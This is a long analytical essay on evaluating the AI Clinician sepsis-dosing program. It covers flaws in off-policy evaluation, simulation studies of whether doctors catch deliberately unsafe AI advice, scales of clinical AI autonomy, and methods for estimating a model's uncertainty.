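In the abstract of the Imperial study, Festor and colleagues claim that retraining improved safety "without negatively impacting model performance". In the results, they more cautiously call the new value "only slightly lower". They expected it to fall because they scored the retrained policy under a harsher reward, which deducted 30 points for each unsafe decision.

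The 9.5-point drop therefore combines penalties with any reduction in survival. In the extreme case where penalties explain none of the drop, nearly five more patients in every hundred would die under the retrained policy, based on the 2018 scale, which is not a small increase.

At the other extreme, penalties explain the whole drop. The retrained program recommended an unsafe dose at 1.9% of decision points. With 14.4 four-hour steps per patient, that is about 0.28 unsafe recommendations per patient, or 8.3 points in penalties. The remaining loss would be only about half a patient per hundred. If the decision points were hourly, with about 58 per patient, the penalties would total 33 points, far more than the whole drop.

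Festor and colleagues are right that the usual trade-off between performance and safety "is not really apparent here", but their comparison could hardly have revealed one because they did not score both policies under the original reward. Doing so would have required no retraining. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls direct comparisons between policies trained on different rewards "ill-posed" for the same reason.

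The harsher reward makes the comparison with doctors harder for the program, because the doctors incurred no penalties. This would count in the program's favour if the doctors' score of zero were credible.

Festor and colleagues declined to estimate what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions because off-policy evaluation is difficult, yet they used it to support their claim that performance had not dropped. The estimate they declined was arguably the easier one. Doctors had left low blood pressure untreated at 15,630 decision points, so the records contain plenty of real outcomes, even if they are hard to interpret. Estimating the value of a whole policy involves the same difficulty, and the policy also departs repeatedly from the doctors' choices during a stay. If off-policy evaluation was too weak to estimate outcomes after these decisions, it was also too weak to support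 the claim about performance.

### Mortality and distance from the recommended dose

Jia and colleagues at York also plotted 90-day mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the doctor gave. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero. They took this to imply that the policy was effective, as Komorowski and colleagues had done in 2018.

A useless policy can produce the same pattern. A program that never recommended a vasopressor would match the doctors' decisions 85% of the time, mostly for patients who were well enough to do without one. The difference between the recommended and actual doses would be largest for patients on the highest doses, who are the sickest and die most often. Mortality would therefore be lowest at zero difference and rise steadily as the difference grew, although following the program would deprive patients in shock of a drug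 they need.

York's results show that the plot does little to distinguish one policy from another. Mortality was lowest at zero difference for both the original and the retrained policy, although one recommended vasopressor far more often than the other.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* uses a better version of this test. It measures the gap between the policy's doses and the doctor's at each step, then uses regression to relate that gap to patients' outcomes while adjusting for other recorded differences between patients. This would reveal the flaw in the program that never gives vasopressor, provided the records captured how sick each patient was. The regression can't adjust for anything the doctor knew but didn't record.

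The decision to stop trying to save a patient is often missing in this way. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) explains that doctors frequently stop vasopressors because a patient is moving to comfort care, not because she has improved, and that the records don't label which reason applied. In the studies it cites, the share of intensive-care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. When patients die after the drug is withdrawn, stopping it looks deadly, which makes any policy that gives more of it look better than it is. The York model and the AI Clinician both give more, and both teams tried to exclude such patients but did so imperfectly.

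### Testing the estimators

Recent work gives little reason to think that a better formula would make these estimates reliable. Fitted Q-evaluation is a common method that trains a model to predict the total reward a policy would earn. According to an abstract in AMIA's *Code Red on the Range* (2026), a conference session on sepsis, this method cannot detect the fault that comfort care introduces.

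The York model and the 2018 AI Clinician both learned from patient records divided into four-hour steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a simulated trial outside sepsis, found that programs trained on fixed time steps can adapt poorly when decisions come at irregular intervals. Standard evaluation on records divided in the same way did not reveal the problem.

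Even when no information is hidden, the estimates may be too uncertain to rank policies. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 thesis, compared three ways of learning vasopressor doses. Two evaluation methods, weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, both gave widely varying results with overlapping confidence intervals.

One way to check an estimated outcome is to compare estimators that fail in different ways. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses fitted Q-evaluation and a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines a fitted model with importance weights. Fitted Q-evaluation can go wrong when it extrapolates beyond the data, and the doubly robust estimator can go wrong when the weights vary too much. The paper therefore treats agreement between them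 as more informative than either result alone.

Scoring a policy that picks doses at random is a more revealing test. *Position* (2024) reported more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which random policies sometimes scored higher than trained ones.

Neither the York paper nor the main text of the Imperial article reports a score for a policy that chooses doses at random. Adding one would take little work. If that policy also scored well above the doctors, a hospital could disregard the other values in the table.

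## Whether doctors catch unsafe advice in simulation

The retrained AI Clinician still recommended an unsafe dose at about one decision point in 50, so its safe use depends on doctors rejecting bad advice. Patient records can't show whether they would, because the doctors in those records never saw the program's recommendations. The main concern, which the York team shared, is automation bias. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, by the Imperial group, emphasises in its definition that a person who accepts a computer's answer as correct may disregard contradictory information or not look for it. A doctor with this bias might approve a dose that her own examination should have ruled out.

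### Six patients and invented advice

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock unit at Imperial's simulation centre. Seventeen had less than five years' experience of intensive care, and the other 21 had five years or more. The University of York's project page gives the number of doctors as 40.

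Each doctor saw six simulated patients with sepsis. She could examine a mannequin, read a handover note and a paper chart, watch a monitor with live readings, and question a nurse, whom a researcher played from a script. She then chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, rated her confidence, and said whether she wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if she was senior herself. A screen then showed the AI's doses with four explanations, and she chose her doses again. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

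The researchers, not an AI, wrote the advice. They based the unsafe doses on the kinds of extreme under- and overdosing in the 2022 Imperial study. One unsafe recommendation was a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. Every doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe, to establish some trust.

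The team told the doctors that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively. According to the trial registration, reproduced in Veeva's *Impact and safety of AI in decision making in the ICU*, the team planned to describe a hypothetical AI without mentioning the AI Clinician. This was sensible because doctors recruited from Imperial's hospitals may have known the program or its developers.

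### Thirteen unsafe doses let through

| | Safe advice (152 decisions) | Unsafe advice (76 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop the advice | 29% | 83% |
| Doctor wants a senior or second opinion | 36% | 57% |
| Average change in fluid dose, mL an hour | 80 | 40 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose, micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Doctors would have stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe recommendations (83%, published 95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and let 13 go ahead. That is a high failure rate for doses that the team deliberately designed so that most clinicians would consider them inappropriate. The confidence interval treats all 76 decisions as independent, even though each doctor made two of them.

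They would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Suppose the retrained AI Clinician gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 19 are unsafe, and doctors react as they did in the simulation. They stop about 16 of the unsafe ones and 284 of the safe ones, so only about one rejection in 19 is of an unsafe dose. Rejecting safe advice does little direct harm, because the patient gets the doctor's usual treatment. But a doctor who disagrees with the program several times a day, almost always about a safe dose, gets little practice at recognising unsafe ones.

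Festor and colleagues report in their abstract that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice and 29% rejected safe advice. The 92%, which is a share of decisions rather than clinicians, isn't comparable with the 29% because it includes seven decisions in which the doctor asked for another opinion without stopping the unsafe advice. If safe advice were counted the same way, the 29% would rise to between 36% and 65%, depending on how many doctors both stopped the advice and asked for another opinion.

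### The doctors' own doses

The AI Clinician advises doctors and does not control the pump, so what they prescribe after reading its advice matters more than their answers to the question about stopping an automatic treatment. Doctors changed at least one of their doses in 105 of the 228 trials (46%).

Doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, eight times as much as after safe advice. Among the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, a doctor's first dose differed from the group average by about 0.04. So unsafe advice changed prescriptions by more than doctors normally differ from one another, although the article doesn't report how much of the change was towards the advice.

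The team also measured how far each doctor moved towards the recommended dose:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

An influence of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. Suppose she first chooses a dose of 0.10. If the AI recommends 0.20 and she moves to 0.11, the influence is 0.1. If the AI recommends 0.80 and she moves to 0.17, the influence is again 0.1, but the change in dose is seven times larger.

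Doctors recognised most of the unsafe doses as unsafe, but the influence of the advice on the doses they chose did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. They did stay well away from the worst values. Among the eye-tracked doctors, final vasopressor doses differed from the unsafe recommendation by 0.30 on average. A partial adjustment towards an extreme dose could still harm a patient, and a count of stopped recommendations would not include it.

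### A senior colleague and a persuasive nurse

Junior doctors would have stopped 79% of the unsafe recommendations and senior doctors 83%. There were so few decisions that this gap amounts to one or two cases. The two groups differed more clearly in how often they asked for help, with juniors doing so 70% of the time and seniors 28%.

Festor and colleagues assumed that a senior doctor would most likely reject any unsafe advice referred to them, but no senior doctor reviewed the referred cases in the study. If seniors caught 83% of the seven referred cases, as the senior participants did with their own patients, the share of unsafe advice caught by doctors would fall only slightly, from 92% to about 91%. The 91% estimate would be too high if the cases that mislead juniors also tend to mislead seniors.

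*Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same experiment, reported the rise from 83% to 92% as statistically significant (p = 0.027). The published article gives a p-value of 0.08. The test isn't very informative in either version, because the 92% includes everyone counted in the 83% and so could not have been lower.

Unsafe advice did prompt doctors to ask for help, with requests rising from 40% before any advice to 57% after unsafe advice. This suggests that some doctors recognised their own uncertainty about a dose. In the two patients whose results the article presents in detail, the doctors whose vasopressor doses moved most towards unsafe advice also tended to be the ones who asked. But asking had no drawbacks in the simulation. On a real unit at night, a junior doctor may have to wake someone up to ask, and may decide that the dose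 is acceptable rather than do so.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it. The published figure of 5% slightly understates the effect because it includes doctors who had already accepted the advice. Among the 17 juniors, the rate was 12%, though two people are too few for a reliable estimate.

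The York team's bow-tie diagrams include, as one of the safeguards, a nurse who takes a concern back to the doctor. The published result covers only the opposite case, in which a nurse argues for a bad dose. An experiment in which the nurse questioned the unsafe advice would have shown whether this safeguard works, and the same actor could have played that role with a different script.

### Where the doctors looked

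The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. They looked at the AI's screen more when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) against 704 for safe advice. They did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that doctors went back to the clinical information to work out what was wrong with the advice.

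This may be less worrying because the doctors had just examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they could recognise an extreme dose without rereading the chart. Doctors might need to check again to catch subtler errors, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that they would.

The screen also showed four explanations of the advice:

- how much better the recommended doses scored than the alternatives
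- the predicted change in short-term mortality
- the five patient features that mattered most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the program

In theory, a doctor who reads a poor explanation for a dose will reject the dose. Doctors fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a group of 19. The researchers acknowledged that they had too few doctors to detect a real difference, so it remains unclear whether doctors consult explanations more when the advice is unsafe.

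The explanations were unlikely to help doctors spot unsafe advice, because the team showed the same ones with the safe and unsafe doses for each patient, to avoid adding another variable to the experiment. The only possible clue was a mismatch between the explanation and the dose. The doctors still rated the explanations highly, at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

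### Explanations and prescriptions

The same group had tested explanations on more doctors in an earlier experiment. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) reports how 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients described on a computer. For each patient, the doctor saw either no advice, the doses that other doctors had chosen, a suggestion from the AI Clinician, or that suggestion with a ranking of the patient features behind it.

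The AI's suggestions shifted doctors' fluid doses by 90 mL an hour and vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with doctors who had no advice. Adding an explanation made no measurable difference, with shifts of 85 and 0.05. Doctors who found the explanations useful followed the advice no more closely than those who didn't. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible, which is a good reason to doubt a recommendation. However, the experiment included no deliberately unsafe advice for them to reject.

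The suggestions also made prescriptions vary more between doctors when the suggested dose was higher than they would normally give, and less when it was lower. Because the AI Clinician tends to recommend more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors do, it might increase disagreement about vasopressor and reduce disagreement about fluid.

Studies outside sepsis give little support to the idea that explanations protect against unsafe AI advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants after receiving correct or deliberately incorrect recommendations with various forms of explanation. The Imperial group cites this experiment as evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from the bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool for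 skin conditions. Persuasive explanations made laypeople trust the tool more, whether it was right or wrong. Clinical training greatly reduced this effect but did not remove it.

On present evidence, a hospital should give very little weight to interpretability, one of the barriers in the York team's diagrams.

### Mistakes that doctors would make themselves

The simulation was much more realistic than patient descriptions on a computer, but in several ways it made unsafe advice easier to catch than it would be on a ward. One recommendation in three was unsafe, a far higher share than the AI Clinician's. The doctors knew they were in an experiment about AI, and they wore tracking glasses and carried a laptop in a backpack. They had no other patients and no time limit. Each session lasted about an hour, so the study couldn't test whether a doctor still checks carefully after months of sensible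 recommendations. The researchers recruited all the doctors through one hospital trust or their own contacts. The doctors made only one hourly decision per patient and didn't see what happened next.

The doctors in the simulation also had to choose exact doses, whereas intensive-care doctors usually set a target, such as a blood pressure, and let the nurse adjust the dose to reach it. A doctor used to working with targets may be slower to notice a wrong dose.

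The most important limitation is that the unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledged could make the stopping rate look too high. The large doses that Ji and colleagues' copy of the AI Clinician recommended after heart surgery were subtler, and a tired doctor could easily accept them.

Doctors are also poor at catching mistakes that they would make themselves.

In the Boston records, doctors left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time when they could have made that mistake (scenario A). If the AI Clinician recommends no treatment for such a patient, a doctor who had already decided on no treatment has no reason to object. Unless doctors behave differently in front of a screen, they would probably reject this advice less than half the time, not 83% of the time. (If some of the doctors' decisions were right, the same advice would be right too.)

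The Imperial team could have shown doctors a random sample of the retrained program's unsafe recommendations, each with the patient's real record, to measure how often doctors catch the program's actual mistakes.

### Imperfect advice in difficult cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, came closer to such a test with a different model. They gave 228 American critical-care physicians descriptions of real, complicated sepsis patients and the model's actual advice on fluids and vasopressors. Five experienced specialists had already scored every available treatment without seeing the advice. A choice counted as optimal if it had the top score for that patient.

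The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice, and withheld it for one patient to see how physicians did on their own.

| Condition | Optimal choices |
|---|---|
| Always following the single recommendation (calculated) | 31.8% |
| Physicians without advice | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown a single recommendation | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
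| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than they would have by following it. This is encouraging for the AI Clinician, which also recommends one pair of doses. They also did better than physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the advice may not have helped.

Physicians succeeded by choosing treatments close to bad advice rather than by rejecting it. Those who saw a recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for those who had not seen it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Many chose a treatment one step away from a poor recommendation, such as the same fluid with a different level of vasopressor. These neighbouring treatments were much more often optimal than treatments further away.

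In an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), some of the same researchers observed 24 intensive-care clinicians as they used AI advice on real sepsis cases. HealthITAnalytics' *AI May Improve Clinician Decision-Making Within ICUs* lists the four behaviours they saw: ignoring the advice, relying on it, considering it and negotiating with it. A yes-or-no question about stopping the advice does not capture negotiation.

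Adjusting a recommendation works well only if a good treatment is close to it, as was often the case for the mildly wrong advice in this experiment. But if a program recommends the maximum vasopressor dose for a patient who needs none, lowering the dose by one step still results in an overdose.

When the model wrongly warned against good treatments, the share of physicians choosing them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. This matters for any software that blocks a dose and alerts the doctor. Doctors can still give a blocked dose, but the result suggests that they often won't. False alerts could therefore do more harm than we would expect given that doctors can ignore them.

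Sivaraman and colleagues also found that their model's estimated advantage over doctors, calculated from old records, disappeared in some kinds of complicated cases. Doctors are most likely to want advice in these cases, where they also have the most difficulty judging whether it is good.

### Learning from patients who recover

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors gradually learn from their patients' outcomes that a program is unreliable. In two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

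In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the "less sensitive" ones. They left about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and on average six or seven of these would have recovered only with the drug. At the end, the physicians still judged the drug more effective in the "highly sensitive" group.

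In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other. They rated its effectiveness at 68 and 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 0.

The task was artificial, because real doctors know far more about a patient than a label, and these physicians had no warning that the AI might be wrong. But learning from outcomes is harder in sepsis, where patients differ widely and deaths have many causes. An intensive-care doctor is unlikely to discover a dangerous pattern in the AI Clinician's advice from her own patients, so a hospital would have to look for it in data from all its patients.

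Festor and colleagues recommended educating doctors about the limits of AI, but that probably won't be enough on its own. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors trained in AI made diagnoses with help from a language model. Those who received some deliberately flawed advice scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those whose advice contained no errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have reduced the drop in scores, but it did not prevent it.

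### Choosing a dose before seeing the advice

In the York team's workflow, the doctor chooses her own doses before seeing the model's advice. The Imperial simulation used the same order, so its 83% applies only to that arrangement. Physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments saw the AI's label before they decided. Physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment could also see the advice when they made their decisions.

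Doctors who made their own decision before seeing the advice rejected bad advice most often, but the order may not be the reason. Their simulation also had the most obviously wrong advice, and the experiments measured different things. No experiment randomly assigned doctors to decide before or after seeing the advice.

There is still a good argument for York's order. A doctor who examines the patient and chooses a dose first will see any evidence against the advice before the program can influence her. Doctors in the simulation did not return to the chart when the advice was unsafe, so if they had seen the advice first and read the chart just as little afterwards, they might have missed the evidence against it. Choosing a dose first is only partial protection, though, because the doctors revised their prescriptions in nearly half of the trials.

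A direct test would randomly split doctors into two groups, show one group unsafe advice before they chose a dose and the other the same advice afterwards, and compare their final prescriptions. Without this test, a hospital that switched to showing the advice first would have no measurement of how often its doctors catch unsafe doses.

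## Levels of autonomy and the model's own uncertainty

The harm a missed error can do depends on how far the AI can act without a doctor. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) set out five levels of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* and illustrated each with drug dosing and self-driving cars.

| Level | Drug dosing | Comparable car | Who makes the final decision and is responsible |
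|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standard care, no AI | No driver assistance | Human |
| 1 | The AI suggests doses, which the doctor can follow or ignore | A satnav suggests a route | Human |
| 2 | The AI changes the doses while a doctor continually checks | The car keeps its lane, with the driver's hands on the wheel | Human |
| 3 | The AI changes the doses unwatched and calls for help when it is very unsure | The car drives itself and asks for help when it can't cope | AI |
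| 4 | The AI changes the doses with no human backup | The car has no controls for a driver | AI |

Level 0 is the baseline against which a hospital would judge the others, for safety as well as performance.

The default changes between levels 1 and 2. If the doctor never looks at the screen, a patient at level 1 gets the treatment the doctor would have given anyway, but a patient at level 2 gets the treatment the AI selected. A system can be at level 2 without controlling the pump, because Festor and colleagues also include systems where a person gives the drug while an expert continuously reviews the AI's output. If nurses began giving the AI Clinician's doses unless a doctor objected, the unit would move from level 1 to level 2 without any change to the software.

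Level 3 is what most people would call true autonomy. The paper's medical example is a ventilator that adapts to the patient by itself to wean her off it sooner. A person may take some time to respond when the system signals that it needs help, but the delay has to be short enough for the task.

At level 4, the AI must handle every situation within its defined use. Festor and colleagues called this unrealistic with 2021 technology, for both cars and drug dosing, and questioned whether healthcare would ever want it. They didn't argue the second point at length, but *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, an interview study, offers a good reason for it. Participants worried that a service might depend on AI functions that people could no longer perform, or that hospitals might not keep enough skilled staff to take over when the AI failed. For example, doctors who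 had left vasopressors to a machine for years would have to dose by hand if it broke down. Caution seems to be the prevailing view even below level 4. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, considers decision support appropriate now but calls for stronger evidence before anyone uses such systems unsupervised.

The last column of the table is the least convincing part of the scale. It equates making a decision with being responsible for it, but a court can't hold a program to account. Somebody else, perhaps the manufacturer or the hospital, would have to answer for a death at level 3, and the paper doesn't specify who. Assigning all the responsibility to the doctor at level 1 is also questionable. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors include Jia and Habli, warns that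 the usual arrangement may reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving her legally accountable.

### Where the AI Clinician stands

Festor and colleagues never assign the AI Clinician a level of autonomy, but a program whose advice the doctor can ignore fits level 1. The Imperial group's descriptions sometimes suggest more autonomy. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* calls the program's dosing suggestions "semi-autonomous", and the levels paper argues that systems with the potential to intervene on patients should count as autonomous.

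These descriptions make more sense once we separate control from discretion. Festor and colleagues put experimental systems that regulate sedation or blood pressure during surgery at level 2 because they change the flow of a drug. But the anaesthetist sets the target for such a system, such as a certain concentration of anaesthetic in the brain. The AI Clinician controls nothing, but nobody tells it which blood pressure to aim for or how to balance fluid against vasopressor. The levels measure only control, so they don't reflect that the AI Clinician has much more discretion than the anaesthetic systems.

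The level of autonomy does not measure risk by itself. In the paper's example, a fully autonomous lawnmower that fails is much less dangerous than a car that leaves its lane on a motorway.

### Two rival scales

*Defining autonomy in medical AI* summarises a proposal that Bitterman and colleagues published in 2020, a year before the Imperial scale, for a risk-based scale to guide regulation and clinical testing. Their measure of risk includes who monitors the patient and responds, whether a human backup is available, and how specific the intended patients and setting are. Festor and colleagues cover the first two in their levels but mention the setting only as a general caution, although it matters a great deal for a program trained on patients from one Boston hospital. Bitterman and colleagues also handle responsibility at level 3 better, because they would ask whether the AI or the clinician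 who took over had caused the error.

The other scale comes from an infusion pump project funded by the same York programme. Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the car industry's six levels, numbered 0 to 5. They put current smart pumps at level 2 because these pumps can automatically check the identity of the drug and the patient. Their level 5 pump gives insulin, learns how the patient responds, and adjusts the rate within programmed limits. It calls a nurse if it predicts that it will lose control of the patient's blood sugar.

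On the Imperial scale that pump would be at level 3, because it acts alone and has a human backup. The smart pump would barely count as autonomous, since checking a barcode involves no decision about the dose. A hospital that reads "level 2" in a product description therefore needs to know which scale the maker used.

A single level of autonomy may also be too crude to describe a whole system. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions*, a 2025 study of intensive care, assigns levels to individual tasks, with partial automation for prescribing and a higher level for analysing data.

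### Why treatment is harder to test than diagnosis

Festor and colleagues give three reasons why evidence is harder to collect for the AI Clinician than for a program that, for example, detects strokes on brain scans.

Doctors have no agreed right treatment for sepsis, and they have several aims that can conflict. For example, a large volume of fluid may improve the heart's output for a while but impair the blood supply to the organs and raise the risk of kidney failure later.

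The AI Clinician also can't practise its decisions, unlike the programs that researchers often train on Atari games. Those programs have all the information they need to choose the best move, but patient measurements show only part of what is happening in the body, so the AI Clinician may be wrong about the patient's state before it chooses a dose.

The third difficulty is tracing an outcome back to a decision. A dose can change blood pressure immediately, kidney function after hours or days, and survival after weeks. It also changes the readings used to choose the next dose. When a patient dies after dozens of decisions, it is hard to tell which ones contributed.

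All three difficulties are as great at level 1 as at level 3, because they come from the disease and the records. Developers' work would therefore be much easier if level 1 required little evidence about the AI.

### Does level 1 demand so little?

Festor and colleagues describe the requirements on a level 1 system as "quite low", because a malfunction "should have minimal impact" on whether people make appropriate decisions. They compare the AI to a satnav. A driver without one can follow signs, and they say the clinical team should likewise still be able to work without the AI.

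I think the satnav argument covers only one kind of failure. A team that can work without the AI is safe if the program crashes (an omission, in York's hazard analysis), but the greater danger at level 1 is that the program keeps running and gives bad advice (an incorrect value).

That analysis, published six months earlier, lists a doctor accepting a sharp dose change from the model as one cause of a sudden change reaching the patient. Habli and Jia co-wrote both papers, so the claim in the levels paper is surprising. The satnav comparison also makes bad advice seem easier for a doctor to notice and correct than it is. A driver can usually see that the satnav has sent her the wrong way and turn round, but a doctor has no agreed correct dose to compare with the advice, and a surge of vasopressor may harm the patient within minutes.

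Later evidence supports the hazard analysis. In the Imperial simulation, doctors let 13 of 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review, found patient-safety concerns in 31 of 140 studies. These included automation bias and time pressure, which can make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Some studies suggested that resident doctors and non-specialists benefit more from AI help but also accept it less critically.

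Suppose a unit has ten patients with sepsis, and the retrained AI Clinician gives each of them six recommendations a day. If 1.9% are unsafe and doctors accept 17% of those, as in the simulation, doctors would accept an unsafe dose roughly once every five days. This is less alarming when compared with level 0, because doctors make such decisions without the program too. But the program's effect on patients could be good or bad, and "minimal" is only a guess.

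A more charitable reading is that "should" describes how a hospital ought to arrange the work. Doctors would choose a dose first, have time to compare it with the advice, and keep enough practice to manage without it. The requirements on the software could then be lower because those on the ward were higher. That would be reasonable, but somebody would have to check that the ward met its requirements.

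### What level 3 asks of a program

A level 3 system must detect when its advice may be inappropriate and request human input. Festor and colleagues state this requirement but don't specify how uncertain the system should be before it requests input.

Sujan and colleagues divide the handover into four choices: when to call, whom to call, what to tell them, and how. If a pump waits to call until it has lost control of the blood sugar, the nurse has no time to prepare, but if it calls whenever it is uncertain, it adds to the alarms. They cite research in which drivers needed up to eight seconds to take back full control of a car, and a doctor elsewhere in the hospital would need much longer.

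Vasopressor dosing is harder to automate than insulin dosing. The insulin pump has an agreed target and a continuous measurement of blood sugar. The AI Clinician has no agreed target and chooses a dose only once every four hours, so it might not detect its own uncertainty until long after the patient had deteriorated. It also has no neutral action to take in the meantime, because stopping the drug could make the patient's blood pressure collapse within minutes, and keeping the dose steady is safe only if her condition is stable.

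In one of the York project's scenarios, an insulin pump switches the patient to a different dosing scale with 70% confidence that the change is needed, and displays an "uncertainty marker" for the clinician. That may be reasonable for insulin, but a vasopressor system would need a rule for each kind of uncertainty, stating whether to act, keep the current dose or return to an earlier one.

An automated system can call for a clinician's help without measuring its own uncertainty. *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes an automated insulin pump that alerts the nurse to intervene when patient information, such as a steroid prescription, means the standard protocol is likely to fail. Engineers can easily test a rule like this, but it covers only the problems that someone anticipated.

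### Chance and lack of data

To handle problems that nobody anticipated, the program needs an estimate of its own uncertainty. *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) presents a proof of concept, built on the AI Clinician's data, that separates two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in what happens to the patient, and *epistemic* uncertainty comes from the program's lack of knowledge, usually because it has seen too few similar cases.

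Suppose 5,000 patients in one state received a dose and 70% survived. That is enough data to estimate the odds of survival well, but the program can't predict which patients will live. Suppose also that six other patients received an unusual dose and all survived. Six patients are too few to estimate the odds reliably. Festor and colleagues say doctors should watch the patient particularly carefully in the first case and give the program's advice little weight in the second.

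An ordinary Q-value hides both, because it is a single average. The team therefore adapted a method called UA-DQN (uncertainty-aware deep Q-network), which Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed for games. Instead of one average, the network predicts a range of possible total rewards as a series of quantiles, from poor outcomes to good ones. The method then compares different versions of the network that all fit the data plausibly:

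(lack of data)² = average over the quantiles of [variance between networks]

(chance)² = variance across the quantiles of [average of the networks]

Take two equally plausible networks and three quantiles, with invented values for one dose.

| | Poor outcome | Middling outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Network B | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Average | 10 | 50 | 90 |

The networks differ by 20 at every quantile, which gives a variance of 100, so the uncertainty from lack of data is 10 points. Their averages at each quantile range from 10 to 90, with a variance of 1,067, so the uncertainty from chance is about 33 points. The two variances add up to 1,167, the variance of all six numbers together. With more data, the networks should converge and the uncertainty from lack of data should shrink, but the uncertainty from chance would remain.

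Clements and colleagues showed that two extra networks are enough to estimate both quantities without bias, but they acknowledged a limitation that matters more for patients than for games. Both networks learn from the same target, which is the immediate reward plus the main network's estimate of the next state's value. The difference between their outputs therefore measures uncertainty about one step, not about the rest of the patient's stay. If a dose often leads to a rare state whose value the main network gets badly wrong, the two extra networks may give the same wrong value.

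### How uncertainty could change the dose

In UA-DQN, caution enters through the choice of action, and the reward stays as it was. (The safety penalties of 2022 work the other way round, by changing the reward.) The program first calculates a score for each action:

score = average total reward − λ × chance

The setting λ determines how strongly the program avoids risk. Clements and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a path along a cliff earned 4.8 points on average, but wind sometimes blew the agent off the edge. A longer, safe path always earned 4. With λ at 0.5, the safe path scores higher if the chance term for the cliff path is above 1.6 points. The cautious agents learned to take the safe path, while an agent with λ at zero kept to the cliff path.

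The same formula would add little for sepsis if the reward were plus 100 for survival and minus 100 for death, as in the AI Clinician. With only two outcomes, the chance term depends only on the survival rate p and, ignoring the discount, equals 200 × √(p(1 − p)). A dose with 80% survival has an average of 60 and a chance term of 80, so subtracting half the chance term gives a score of 20. A dose with 85% survival has an average of 70 and a chance term of about 71, which gives a score of 34. The second dose ranks higher on both average and score.

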